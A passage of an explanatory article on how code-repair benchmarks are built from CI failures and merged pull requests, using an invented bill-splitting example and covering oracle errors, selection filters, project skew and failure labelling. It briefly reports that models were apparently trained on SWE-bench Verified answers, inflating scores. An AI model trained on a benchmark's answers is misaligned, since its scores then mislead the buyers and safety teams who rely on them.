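# Building code-repair benchmarks from continuous-integration failures and developer commits: how they mislead and how to guard against it

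## What these benchmarks are and where their data come from

A code-repair benchmark is a collection of broken programs, each with an automatic check of whether a proposed repair works. Researchers give a language model one broken program at a time, ask it to change the code, run the check on the result, and report the pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the change passes. For a long time, researchers commonly planted the bugs themselves because finding real ones was laborious. Many of today's benchmarks instead take their bugs from the recorded history of real software projects, where a developer once broke something and a later change fixed it. Researchers can collect thousands of realistic tasks this way with fairly little effort. But many of these benchmarks' problems arise because the developers wrote the bug reports, fixes and tests for one another.

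### How a project records a bug and its fix

Splitbill, an invented example, is a small Python program that divides a restaurant bill. Its code is in a repository, a folder whose full history is recorded by a program called Git. Developers add to that history by making commits, which are saved changes to one or more files. Each commit has a unique identifier, and anyone with a copy of the repository can return it to its state at a given commit.

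Splitbill rounds each share down to the cent, so when a user splits 10.00 three ways, each share is 3.33 and a cent is lost. The user notices and opens an issue, a public note that reports a problem or suggests an improvement. A developer, Mira, takes on the issue and starts a branch, which GitHub, the site that hosts the project, defines as a parallel version of the repository. She can work there without affecting the main version. Her first commit adds a test, a few lines of code that call the splitting function with 10.00 and three people and check that it returns 3.34, 3.33, 3.33. The test becomes part of the project's test suite, the collection of all such tests. Then she opens a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers merge her branch into the main version.

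The pull request starts a run of continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and checks a project automatically each time a developer submits a change. GitHub's *Continuous integration* guide lists not only tests but also style checkers, security checks and measures of how much code the tests exercise. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, a file in the repository defines each workflow. *ComBench* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a workflow contains jobs, each on its own virtual machine, and that a job runs its steps in order. Splitbill's workflow has one job with three steps: install Python, check the formatting, and run the test suite. Mira has not repaired anything yet, so her new test fails, which makes the step, the job and the run fail too. The service keeps a log of everything the job printed.

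Her second commit changes the function so that, after rounding down, it hands out the leftover cents one at a time, starting with the first person. The service runs the workflow again, everything passes, and a maintainer merges the branch. The history now contains a complaint in a user's words, a broken version with a failing run and its log, a repaired version with a passing run, and a test that fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one. The line-by-line difference between the two versions is called a patch.

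### The hand-curated model

*Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) originally contained 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs, and each bug came with a test suite that exposes it. The current version has 854 usable bugs from 17 projects. Each bug must have a filed issue that the fixing commit's message mentions. The fix must be in a single commit and change source code, as opposed to configuration, documentation or tests. At least one test must reliably fail before the fix and pass after it. The maintainers then remove unrelated changes from the fix by hand.

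Mira's bug would meet these rules if Splitbill were a Java program and her second commit's message named the issue. Hand curation is slow, and the collection took about a decade to grow by 500 bugs. The automated benchmarks kept the before-and-after test but were designed to avoid most of the manual labor.

### Mining CI runs

One way is to start from the CI service's archive, as *BugSwarm* (Tomassi, Dmeiri and colleagues, 2019) did with Travis CI, then the most popular cloud CI service for GitHub projects. Its program downloads a project's entire run history, groups the runs by branch or pull request, orders each group by time, and looks for a failed run followed directly by a passed run. Within those two runs it matches jobs that used the same configuration, so that the changed result should come from the code rather than the environment. A match is called a fail-pass pair. In Splitbill,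 the runs on Mira's first and second commits make one.

Across 670 Java and Python projects, the program examined about 10.2 million jobs, including 2.5 million that had failed, and found 447,790 fail-pass pairs. Tomassi and colleagues then tried to rerun 55,586 of the pairs in Docker containers, which are sealed packages containing a program, its tools and its operating system. They reproduced the original results for 3,091 pairs.

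The method assumes that the next commit after a failure fixed the bug. Tomassi and colleagues acknowledged that this commit may just delete the faulty code or switch off the failing test, and other researchers later disputed how many of the pairs were useful for studying repair. GitHub's guide likewise says only that when a test fails, a recent change "may have caused the failure", so the change may also be unrelated.

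GitHub Actions appeared in November 2019 and has since become the leading CI service, according to *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026). Newer benchmarks mine its records instead. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) pairs a failing commit with the nearest later commit on the same branch that passes the same workflow. It contains 567 failures from 103 Python projects. Li and colleagues include only C and C++ code that fails to compile, and kept 200 cases from four large projects (OpenSSL, Bitcoin, RocksDB and LLVM).

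### Mining merged pull requests

The best-known benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), does not use CI records. It started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, were linked to an issue in their text with a phrase such as "fixes #24", and edited at least one file with a word like "test" in its path. The last condition suggested that the contributor had supplied a test for the change. This left 11,407 candidates.

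Their script then splits each pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and a reference patch, which contains everything else. The SWE-bench literature also calls the reference patch the gold patch. For Mira's pull request, the test patch is the 10.00 test and the reference patch is her new rounding code. The starting point is the code before either of her commits.

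Next comes a trial run of every candidate:

1. Install the project as it was before the pull request.
2. Add the test patch and run the tests in the files it touches.
3. Add the reference patch and run the same tests again.

Jimenez and colleagues kept a candidate only if every stage worked and at least one test went from failing to passing, which they call a fail-to-pass test. Tests that passed both times are called pass-to-pass tests and are used to catch repairs that break something else. They also threw out candidates whose first run produced errors typical of missing names, since the tests may call a function that exists only in the developer's fix, under a name no solver could guess. These checks left 2,294 tasks, of which 850 (37%) come from Django, a framework for building websites.

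A model under test gets the issue text and the code, but not the tests. The grader installs the project, adds the test patch and then the model's patch, and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests succeed, with no partial credit. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so for many tasks, deciding whether the patch resolves the issue depends mostly on one test written by one developer.

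The projects average 438,000 lines of code, while the average reference patch changes about 33 lines. When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks while relying on a keyword search to find the relevant files.

### What each route finds and misses

If Mira had committed her test and fix together, as many developers do, the CI service would have recorded no failing run, so there would be no fail-pass pair. Tomassi and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their method. The pull-request route would still yield the task, because it creates the failure by adding the tests without the fix.

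If a new release of the formatting tool starts to reject Splitbill's code, somebody might reformat three files to get the workflow passing again. The pull-request route would miss this fix because no user complained and nobody wrote a test, but the CI route would turn it into a task. Dependency conflicts, broken configuration and style violations mostly reach benchmarks this way, and Muna and colleagues sort the failures in their benchmark into 12 categories. The CI route can also use pull requests that the maintainers never merged, as BugSwarm does.

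The routes also differ in what the model has to read. An issue is a person's description of wrong behavior. A CI log is machine output, often very long, and the useful line may be among thousands about installing packages. Muna and colleagues go further and write that issue-driven benchmarks assume information about the fault's location is available. That seems too strong for SWE-bench, where much of the difficulty was finding the place to edit. In the first experiments, the keyword search was run with several limits on how much text to return, and at the middle limit it found, for almost half of the tasks, none of the files the developer had edited.

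Older repair research used benchmarks such as Defects4J, where a tool can run the failing test and work from it. By contrast, Martinez and Franch (2026) point out in *What's in a Benchmark?* that SWE-bench withholds the tests because developers rarely have a failing test when a bug report arrives.

### The parts of a task record

Every finished task has the same five parts, however it was produced. The last, the oracle, is the automated check for whether a repair counts as correct.

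| Part | SWE-bench | CI-Repair-Bench | Splitbill, by the pull-request route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository snapshot | The commit on which the pull request builds | The failing commit | The code before Mira's first commit |
| Description or log | Text of the linked issues | Logs of the failed jobs | The complaint about the missing cent |
| Reference patch | The pull request's changes outside test files | The smallest part of the developer's changes that makes the workflow pass | The new rounding code |
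| Environment | A container with the project installed | GitHub's own machines, which the workflow sets up | Python and the project's libraries |
| Oracle | The listed fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests | Every job in a streamlined copy of the workflow | The 10.00 test plus the tests that already passed |

The environment has needed the most rework. Jimenez and colleagues at first prepared one environment by hand for each release version of a project, as a compromise between reliability and effort. SWE-bench now has a separate Docker image for each task.

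### Two ways a grade can be wrong

Splitbill's oracle passes a repair only if it returns 3.34, 3.33, 3.33. If a model's repair gives the spare cent to the last person, it returns 3.33, 3.33, 3.34 and the test fails, even though the shares add up to 10.00 and the user who filed the issue would be satisfied. This is a false rejection, in which the oracle marks a correct repair as wrong.

Another model writes code that gives the first person one extra cent whenever anything is left over. This gives the expected answer when the test splits 10.00 among three people, but it splits 20.00 into 6.67, 6.66 and 6.66, which is again a cent short. Unless another test covers such a bill, the oracle accepts the repair. A wrong or incomplete repair that the oracle marks as correct is called a false acceptance.

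The two errors pull the pass rate in opposite directions. Let *c* be the share of tasks that a model really repairs, *r* the share of correct repairs that the oracle rejects and *a* the share of wrong repairs that it accepts. Then

pass rate = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*

With *c* = 60%, *r* = 10% and *a* = 15%, the pass rate is 54% + 6% = 60%. This matches the true share of correct repairs, even though the oracle has misjudged 12 tasks in every hundred. A weak model produces mostly wrong repairs, so false acceptances cause most of the error in its score. False rejections matter more as models improve, and with *r* = 10% a model that repaired everything correctly would score only 90%. Both rates also depend on the model as well as the benchmark, since a model that happens to write code the way the original developers did will have fewer correct repairs rejected than an equally good one that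 does not.

### What people do with the scores

AI companies report these benchmark scores in their announcements, usually the score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that software engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark a standard metric in frontier model releases, but also says the company has stopped reporting the score because an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had been trained on the answers.

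Makers of coding tools also compete on these scores. Martinez and Franch found 133 entries for Verified and 79 for Lite, a smaller subset of 300 tasks, on the public leaderboards as of September 2025. Half of the 212 entries came from companies, and many were for products on sale, such as Amazon's Q Developer assistant. Anyone who chooses between two such products by score is assuming that a gap of a few points reflects better repairs.

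Laboratories also use coding scores to judge how dangerous a model might be. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a procedure for identifying and guarding against severe risks from OpenAI's models, includes tracking and forecasting progress on autonomous software engineering. Buyers lose most from false acceptances, which make a tool look better than it is. A safety team has more reason to fear false rejections, because a model that looks less capable than it is may be released with fewer safeguards than it needs.

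## Choosing projects and failures

Benchmark builders cannot use every failure on GitHub. Many projects hardly ever run CI, GitHub deletes old logs, and some workflows need passwords or machines that outsiders don't have. So builders set filters, or rules for which projects and failures to keep. Most filters have a sensible practical reason, but each one changes the mix of failures in the benchmark, and a model's pass rate depends heavily on that mix.

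### The filters behind CI-Repair-Bench

Muna and colleagues collected their failures in early 2025 from Python projects with at least 1,000 stars and forks. A star is a user's bookmark of a project and a fork is a user's own copy of it, so both are rough measures of popularity. This rule excludes student exercises and abandoned experiments, but also Splitbill and almost every other small project.

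Each project also needed some activity within the previous 90 days, because GitHub deletes logs after 90 days by default. Moriconi, Durieux and colleagues note in *GHALogs* that owners can shorten this to one day. In October 2023 they counted the CI runs of about 239,000 projects with more than 100 stars. Over the latest 90 days, 78% had no runs on GitHub Actions, and only 12% had 30 or more. A benchmark made from these logs therefore leaves out most public projects, including many fairly popular ones. It also draws its failures from one short period, so a single event, such as a popular style checker changing its rules, could affect many tasks.

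The changes between the failing and the passing commit had to include at least one Python file. Suppose a new release of a library breaks Splitbill, and Mira fixes the problem by writing the older version number into the project's list of required libraries. The benchmark would leave this failure out, but would have kept it if she had also corrected a typo in a Python file before the next passing run. This rule is odd, because Muna and colleagues criticize other benchmarks for allowing repairs only to source code. Their own benchmark lets a model edit dependency lists and configuration files, and it contains many dependency failures, but the rule removes those that a developer fixed by editing only a configuration file.

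Muna and colleagues also dropped workflows that need secrets (passwords and access keys stored by the project) or self-hosted runners (machines the project supplies in place of GitHub's). Nobody outside the project can rerun these workflows. Dropping them removes tests that log in to an outside service or need special hardware. They also excluded failures with unstable results and workflows whose names suggested releases, deployment or documentation. Documentation workflows are fairly common. In *Stuck on Red?*, Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the purposes of about 155,000 workflows and found that 12.7% build or publish documentation. Only 4 of the 893 failure labels in CI-Repair-Bench concern documentation.

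### Large C++ projects and one-function fixes

For ComBench, Li and colleagues wanted C and C++ projects with 100,000 to a million lines of code, frequent commits, and a mature and stable CI setup. They reasoned that large projects produce failures that involve many files, and that a stable setup produces fewer failures caused by the CI machines themselves. They searched 90 days of logs from the four projects they chose for compilation errors only, so the benchmark excludes failing tests, style violations and dependency conflicts.

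Some projects set the compiler to treat every warning as an error. Li and colleagues left out the resulting failures because they depend on each project's policy, though developers still have to fix them. A ComBench score therefore measures repair of true compilation errors in very large, well-run projects. It may be a poor guide to repair in a small C++ project with a messy build.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Defects4C*, also built a C and C++ benchmark, but from commits instead of CI logs. They took the 500 most-starred projects and collected commits from 2015 to 2023 whose messages contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error". This gave them about 38 million commits, which they reduced in four steps:

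1. They removed duplicates, very large changes and commits that were no longer available, which left about 9 million.
2. They kept commits that change exactly one function, a named block of code that does one job, and that come with a test suite. This left 76,000.
3. They kept only commits with at least one fail-to-pass test. This left 3,785.
4. Human annotators read each one to confirm that it fixed a real bug, and 248 remained.

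Wang and colleagues restricted the benchmark to single functions because existing repair tools mostly handle fixes of that size, so they chose the tasks partly to suit the tools under test. They acknowledge that this leaves out bugs that span several functions or files, such as those involving both a function and its declaration (the line that tells the rest of the program how to call it). In ComBench, problems with undeclared or conflicting names are the largest category, with 85 of the 200 tasks. The two benchmarks therefore test quite different C and C++ repair skills.

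The rule probably also makes the benchmark easier. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, had up to 10 attempts at each bug, with error messages as feedback. It repaired 17 of the 125 bugs with a one-line fix and 11 of the 179 whose fix was one continuous block of lines, but none of the 46 whose fix was scattered across a function. If this trend holds for fixes that extend beyond a single function, the excluded bugs would have been even harder.

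Defects4C also includes 102 security vulnerabilities, which Wang and colleagues took from a public catalogue of known flaws rather than from the keyword search. Of these, 72 are memory errors, compared with 20 of the 248 ordinary bugs. Even within one benchmark, the types of bugs collected depended heavily on the source.

### Failures that leave no trace

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some selection. Suppose Mira's first attempt at the rounding function has a missing bracket. The workflow fails, and CI blocks the merge until she adds the bracket. A benchmark built from merged pull requests compares the code before her branch with the finished pull request, so the missing bracket never appears in the benchmark.

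Li and colleagues argue that benchmarks that rely on merged history mostly contain bugs that got past the project's tests and reviewers. Such benchmarks are useful for judging a tool that works through a list of reported bugs, but they are a poor guide to a tool that helps developers while a change is still in progress, when many of the failures are simple and short-lived.

Other common rules further narrow the selection of merged pull requests. *SIExBench* (2026), a benchmark about leaks of sensitive information, follows the usual practice of matching each issue to exactly one merged pull request that includes test changes. According to its description, this excludes issues without tests, fixes spread over several pull requests, and fixes that need changes outside the code. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), which covers less common programming languages, also leaves out automated dependency updates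 and pull requests written by bots.

Mining CI logs also has a survivorship problem, because a fail-pass pair exists only if the workflow passed again. Among the 21 projects in *Beyond the YAML File* (2026), some teams fixed failures within hours, while others tolerated them for days or months, or ignored them until somebody removed the workflow. A failure that a team never fixes produces no pair, and a slow fix may come after GitHub has deleted the failure log. Both routes therefore miss the problems that nobody solved, which probably include some of the hardest.

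Many failures also go away without a repair. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues studied 30.9 million runs from 2026 and grouped them into failing streaks, each an unbroken series of failures of one workflow. Of these streaks, 41.8% ended on the same commit, with no change to the project. They read the logs of a sample of 100 streaks and found that the ones that ended this way most often came from network trouble or an outside service. It makes sense to leave such failures out of a repair benchmark, since there is no patch to find. But a developer who uses a repair tool will meet them regularly, and the right response is often to rerun the workflow.

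Reruns can also hide failures, because GitHub's API lists only the last attempt at each workflow run. A run that failed and then passed on a rerun looks like a success. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues had to request more than 200,000 earlier attempts separately to recover the missing failures.

ComBench shows how uneven this selection can be. Li and colleagues started with 11,767 logs of failed jobs and extracted 4,960 compilation errors. They found a matching fix for 417 of them, and 200 tasks remained after they removed duplicates and reproduced the failures. For RocksDB, a database project, they found a fix for 146 of 265 errors (55%). For LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, they found one for 168 of 4,412 (4%). Some of the missing fixes may exist in places they didn't search, but the LLVM tasks still represent a small and possibly unusual part of LLVM's failures.

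### A few projects supply most of the tasks

LLVM nevertheless supplies 105 of ComBench's 200 tasks, RocksDB 64, OpenSSL 19 and Bitcoin 12. CI-Repair-Bench draws its 567 tasks from 103 projects, but agno contributes 84 of them, axolotl contributes 51, and the top six projects contribute 44%. Muna and colleagues explain that projects with stricter or more frequent checks produce more usable failures. The pattern is also common in pull-request benchmarks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes a large collection of tasks in many languages, notes that a small set of core projects accounts for most of the tasks that a program can check automatically.

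*RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark of more realistic user requests, includes a handy measure of this skew, the effective number of repositories:

N_eff = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k²)

Here *k* is the number of projects and each *p* is one project's share of the tasks. N_eff equals *k* when all projects have equal shares and falls toward 1 as one project's share approaches 100%. ComBench's shares are 52.5%, 32%, 9.5% and 6%, which give an N_eff of about 2.6, so its four projects are about as varied as 2.6 equal ones. The published counts for CI-Repair-Bench give an N_eff of about 21 for its 103 projects.

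Skew toward one project can decide which model ranks first. Li and colleagues gave each model the relevant files and the compiler's messages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced code that compiled on 116 of the 200 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 114. Gemini led by 65 to 59 on LLVM, while Claude led by 7 to 3 on Bitcoin. If each of the four projects counted equally, Claude would lead by 58.5% to 53.4%. Twelve Bitcoin tasks are too few to rank the models reliably, so the reversed ranking is no more trustworthy than the original. But the original ranking depends on LLVM making up more than half of the benchmark.

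The same failure can also recur many times within one project. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues found that 75.8% of failing runs directly followed another failing run of the same workflow, and in the sample they read, failures in a streak usually had the same cause. A random sample of failing runs will therefore be mostly repeats. Counting each streak once helps, but some workflows have far more streaks than others. When the researchers took one random streak from each workflow, the median time a workflow stayed broken rose from 1.9 to 7.7 hours.

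### How the failure type changes the score

Muna and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (August 2025 version) and GPT-4o-mini (July 2024 version) and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-Chat on all 567 tasks. Each model summarized the log, chose the suspicious files and lines, and produced one patch, with no second try after seeing the result. GPT-5-mini repaired 18.9% of the tasks, DeepSeek-Coder 15.9%, DeepSeek-Chat 13.2% and GPT-4o-mini 7.9%.

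Much stronger models have come out since, and nobody appears to have published their scores on this benchmark. These numbers are therefore weak evidence of what models can repair in late 2026, but they show how much the result depends on the type of failure. The 567 tasks have 893 labels because a task can have several labels if several things were wrong.

| Failure type | Labels | GPT-5-mini repaired | DeepSeek-Coder repaired |
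|---|---|---|---|
| Linting (code-quality rules, such as no unused imports) | 208 | 37 (17.8%) | 36 (17.3%) |
| Dependency conflicts | 148 | 10 (6.8%) | 6 (4.1%) |
| Formatting (spacing and layout) | 121 | 43 (35.5%) | 33 (27.3%) |
| Test failure | 115 | 15 (13.0%) | 11 (9.6%) |
| Runtime error | 85 | 9 (10.6%) | 14 (16.5%) |
| Syntax error | 68 | 7 (10.3%) | 10 (14.7%) |
| Package installation | 48 | 0 | 1 (2.1%) |
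| Configuration | 34 | 1 (2.9%) | 3 (8.8%) |
| Environment | 32 | 1 (3.1%) | 1 (3.1%) |
| Assertion error | 28 | 2 (7.1%) | 1 (3.6%) |
| Documentation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Type checking | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Formatting failures are easy to repair, partly because the log shows the file and the broken rule. The procedure also lets the model run the project's own formatting tool instead of rewriting the code by hand. A package that fails to install is much harder to fix, since the log often doesn't show which setting to change. GPT-5-mini still failed on almost two thirds of the formatting labels, partly because a repair counts only if the whole workflow passes, and many tasks have a second problem. Tasks have 1.6 labels on average, while the ones GPT-5-mini repaired have about 1.2. CI jobs also tend to stop at the first error, so the second problem may not appear in the log at all.

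Formatting and linting make up 329 of the 893 labels, or 37%. In *Why Do GitHub Actions Workflows Fail?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) read the logs of a random sample of 375 failed runs from Java projects with at least 100 stars. Only 26 runs (7%) had failed the project's code-quality checks. Failing tests accounted for 120 (32%), and missing or conflicting dependencies for 78 (21%). Java and Python projects differ, and counting runs is not the same as counting labels, so the filters can't explain the whole gap. Still, the mix in CI-Repair-Bench may not be typical of CI failures in general.

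### One model, two scores

If each task had only one label, the overall score would be a weighted average:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Each *w* is a failure type's share of the benchmark, and each *s* is the model's success rate on that type. If half of a benchmark's tasks were formatting failures and half were test failures, GPT-5-mini would score 0.5 × 35.5% + 0.5 × 13.0%, or about 24.3%, at the rates above. If 10% were formatting failures and 90% were test failures, it would score 0.1 × 35.5% + 0.9 × 13.0%, or about 15.3%. The first score is about 60% higher only because that benchmark has a larger share of formatting failures.

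The ranking can also change. GPT-5-mini beats DeepSeek-Coder in the published results, but on a benchmark with equal numbers of runtime and syntax errors, DeepSeek-Coder would win by 15.6% to 10.4%. This reversal rests on differences of only five runtime errors and three syntax errors, which could easily be due to chance. Still, a company that wants a tool mainly to fix crashes has little reason to trust a ranking that depends so much on formatting.

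### Deciding what the score should describe

The best protection is to write down the target population before collecting anything. A builder might choose "failures on pull requests in Python projects of any size, where a change to the project's files fixed the problem". Every later filter can then be checked against that description. The rule about Python files would conflict with it, and so would the minimum of 1,000 stars. The builder may still need such rules, but would know to report them as departures from the target. Star thresholds range from 10 in *Longtail-SWE* to 1,000 in CI-Repair-Bench, with *SWE-rebench V2* using 25 for the most common languages.

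The builder also needs to know the mix of failures in that population. Reading a modest random sample is enough for a rough answer. Zheng and colleagues chose 375 runs because that many give an estimate of a share to within about 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It would be better to sample streaks than single runs, and to take at most one from each workflow, so that one broken for a month doesn't fill the sample.

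Once the builder knows the mix of failure types, they can sample by stratum, dividing the candidates into groups by type and drawing a set number from each. This also helps with rare types. CI-Repair-Bench has only 4 documentation labels and 2 type-checking labels, far too few to measure performance on either. A builder who cares about those types can collect more of them than their natural share, then give each one less weight in the overall score. If the builder publishes the result for each type, a reader with a different mix of failures can calculate a score for that mix.

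Capping the number of tasks per project limits the skew but shrinks the benchmark. With a cap of 20, CI-Repair-Bench would shrink from 567 tasks to 440, but its effective number of projects would roughly double, from 21 to 42. The same cap would cut ComBench from 200 tasks to 71 and raise its effective number of projects only from 2.6 to 3.9, because it has just four projects. Adding projects would help ComBench more. Clustered tasks also widen the uncertainty around a score, so a cap can reduce precision by less than the drop in task count suggests.

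Builders should publish how many candidates each filter removed. Li and colleagues give these counts for every project, and Wang and colleagues give them for each step. Muna and colleagues describe their filters in detail but not how many failures each one removed, so readers can't tell which mattered most.

*RealSWE* sets a good example by comparing the 381 tasks it selected, from a pool of 1,229 in two existing benchmarks, with the 848 it excluded. The paper compares how often a model solves them, how large the patches are and which projects they come from. Django makes up 22.5% of the excluded tasks, while no project makes up more than 12.3% of the selected ones. A builder who mines CI failures could do much the same by running one cheap model on a sample of the failures that a filter removed but that still run. If the model does much better or worse on them than on the tasks that stayed,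 the filter has changed the benchmark's difficulty.

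## Deciding what each failure was

GitHub records that a job failed and keeps the log for a while, but it doesn't record the type of failure. A builder who wants a set number of each type therefore has to classify the failures. The table lists six things that could make Splitbill's workflow fail.

| What happened | What the log shows | What puts it right |
|---|---|---|
| Bug: the function loses a cent | The 10.00 test fails | A change to the function |
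| Obsolete test: Mira decides that the last person should pay the spare cent, but the test still expects the first person to | The 10.00 test fails | A change to the test |
| Broken dependency: a new release of a library changes how it rounds | The 10.00 test fails | The older release, or a change to the function |
| Flaky test: a test compares two dates, and the run crosses midnight | The date test fails | A rerun, and later a sturdier test |
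| Style violation: a line is too long | The formatting check names the file and line | Reformatting |
| Outage: the server that supplies Python packages is down | Installation fails | Waiting, then a rerun |

The first three rows have the same log but need different repairs, so anyone who reads only the log has to guess the cause. Many labelling schemes mix symptoms with causes. CI-Repair-Bench, for example, includes both "test failure" (a symptom) and "dependency conflicts" (a cause) among its 12 types.

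### Inferring the cause from the fix

A researcher can also look at what the developers changed to make the workflow pass. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, did this for 61 mature Java projects on Travis CI to find out how often a failing test had caught a real bug. They started with 101 projects that actively used the service and dropped the fifth with the most failures and the fifth with the fewest. The remaining projects had 106,738 builds (Travis CI's word for runs). Tests failed in 18.4% of the builds, and another 14.5% broke before the tests could start, for instance because the code didn't compile.

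The researchers looked only at test failures that lasted for a single build, with a pass before and a pass after, and found 1,381 of them. They reran each failing build three times. Many no longer worked, usually because a library had disappeared or Travis CI had dropped a feature, which left 935 failures. In 120 of these (12.8%) the three reruns disagreed with each other, so the researchers labelled them flaky. They sorted the other 815 by the files that the developers had changed in the fix:

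- In 58.7%, the developers changed program code but no tests. The researchers counted these as real bugs.
- In 19.3%, they changed only tests. The researchers counted these as broken or obsolete tests.
- In 22.0%, they changed both. On average 30% of the changed lines were in test files, so the researchers counted 30% of this group as test defects and the rest as bugs.

The published result is that 74.1% of the non-flaky failures were bugs and 25.9% were broken or obsolete tests. Of all 935 failures, 64.6% were bugs, 22.6% were broken or obsolete tests and 12.8% were flaky, so the program itself was not at fault in about a third of cases.

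The researchers divided the mixed group fairly arbitrarily, as they partly acknowledge. Developers often update a test while fixing a bug, so bugs could account for anywhere from 58.7% to 80.7% of the non-flaky failures. The flaky share is probably too low, because the researchers counted a failure as not flaky if all three reruns passed, even though the same code had failed before. They also read seven of the tests that had needed repair. The developers of one already knew that it gave inconsistent results, and another had broken because it relied on a case-insensitive database and then ran on a case-sensitive one.

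The method also assumes that developers fixed the actual cause of the failure. If a developer disables a test that caught a real bug, the fix touches only test files, so the method labels the failure a test defect. Still, the fix is often the only evidence that distinguishes a bug from an obsolete test, so it makes sense to use it together with the log. Muna and colleagues do this in CI-Repair-Bench, basing each label on both the errors in the log and the validated fix.

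### Searching the log for patterns

Builders who mine thousands of logs usually start with regular expressions, which are search patterns that can contain wildcards. ComBench is a good example because Li and colleagues describe their procedure in detail. They first found the workflows that run a compiler or a build tool, then downloaded the log of every failed job. From there, their program works as follows:

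1. Delete timestamps and other clutter.
2. Throw out any line that matches an exclusion word, such as "test", "warning:" or "clang-format" (a formatting tool).
3. Keep a remaining line only if it matches a required pattern, such as ": error:" or "undefined reference", and looks like a compiler message. Most of these begin with a file name, a line number and a column number.
4. Add the context. This is up to 20 earlier lines that trace how the compiler reached the file, and up to 15 later lines with its notes. Stop at the next separate error or warning.
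5. Compare the message with the rules for eight categories in a fixed order, and use the first category that matches. The order is warning as error, declaration, type, syntax, template, member, function, semantic.
6. Merge jobs on the same commit that produced identical errors.

Suppose a C++ version of Splitbill produces this line:

`split.cpp:14:9: error: unused variable 'spare' [-Werror=unused-variable]`

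The line has no exclusion word and has the right form, so it reaches step 5. The text in square brackets marks a warning that the project's settings have turned into an error. The first rule catches this, which is how Li and colleagues find and drop such failures. If the declaration rule came first and mentioned variables, the same line might enter the benchmark as a declaration error.

Dropping these failures is reasonable for a benchmark of compilation errors, since the code is valid C++ and would compile in a project with looser settings. But a benchmark builder could keep them as a separate group with its own score, with little extra work.

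The other steps can go wrong too. If the program searches for "test" as plain text, it will discard a real compilation error in a file named `split_test.cpp`. The rules also run in a fixed order, so a message that fits both the declaration and the member rule always counts as a declaration error. Some of ComBench's many declaration errors may therefore fit another category equally well.

The program extracted 4,412 compilation errors from 5,004 LLVM logs but only 162 from 3,938 OpenSSL logs. This may be because OpenSSL's failed jobs were mostly test failures, or because the program's patterns suited LLVM's logs better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may have the wrong label. Three experts checked the 200 tasks in the benchmark, but that check can't find errors that the program missed.

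*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* describes a sensible way to write the patterns. The researchers read ten random logs from failed jobs and turned each error message into a pattern, with a wildcard in place of details such as package names. They ran the patterns over all the logs, read ten unmatched logs, wrote more patterns, and repeated this until they found no useful new ones. Then they grouped the patterns into 15 categories, of which flaky tests, network trouble and dependency problems were the most common. This process finds errors that the patterns miss, but somebody also has to read logs that already have a label to find patterns that match the wrong logs.

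### Asking people and language models

People make mistakes with logs too, and *LogChunks* (Brandt, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) measured how often. Brandt read 797 failed Travis CI logs from 80 projects and copied out the passage that explained each failure. An early comparison with a second labeller showed that people can reasonably disagree about which passage describes the main error. The team then emailed 246 developers whose commits had started these builds and asked whether the passage was right. The replies covered 144 logs, and the passage was wrong for 12 of them (8%).

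In one of the 12, Brandt had copied a compiler warning, and the developer wanted to add the line stating that the project treats warnings as errors. In others, she had picked an error that the build later ignored. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because clicking to confirm a passage is easier than searching a long log for a better one, and most of the developers didn't reply.

A language model can read far more logs than a person, but irrelevant messages easily mislead it. *LogSage* (2025), which describes a system for diagnosing CI failures, notes that raw logs often contain many warnings and errors unrelated to the failure. A model given the whole log may reason badly or make up an explanation. The system therefore first selects lines with failure-related keywords and favors the end of the log, where the decisive error usually appears. This helps, but it has the same weakness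 as pattern matching, because the model never sees the lines that the filter removes.

*Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (2026) tested a model on 76 past failures in the pipeline that delivers SAP HANA, a commercial database. Without background knowledge of the pipeline, the model correctly identified the failed job in 64 cases (84%). Finding the cause is harder. In 13 failures, the failed job was only waiting for a build on another server, and that build had compilation errors. The team running the pipeline couldn't repair these failures and had to contact the developers responsible for the build.

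### The dispute over BugSwarm

A benchmark's size can also depend on how its failures are labeled. Tomassi and colleagues published BugSwarm as 3,091 fail-pass pairs for testing tools that find and repair faults. They reported that 46.1% of the pairs had failing tests, 31.6% had a failed job without a failing test, and 22.3% stopped with an error, typically a dependency problem. They also read 320 of the Java pairs, allowing several labels per pair. The most common label, given to 94 pairs, was logic error, such as a loop that runs once too often.

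Later that year, Durieux and Abreu (2019), in *Critical Review of BugSwarm for Fault Localization and Program Repair*, argued that only 112 of the pairs (3.6%) were suitable for this purpose. They started from what repair tools of the time needed: a fault in the source code, a failing test that exposes it, a known way to run the program, a bug that appears only once in the benchmark, and a human fix to compare against. They turned these needs into eight filters and kept a pair only if:

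1. the failure and the fix had reproduced in all five attempts;
2. its Docker image was available;
3. the failing and passing versions differed;
4. no other pair had the same failing commit;
5. no other pair had the same change;
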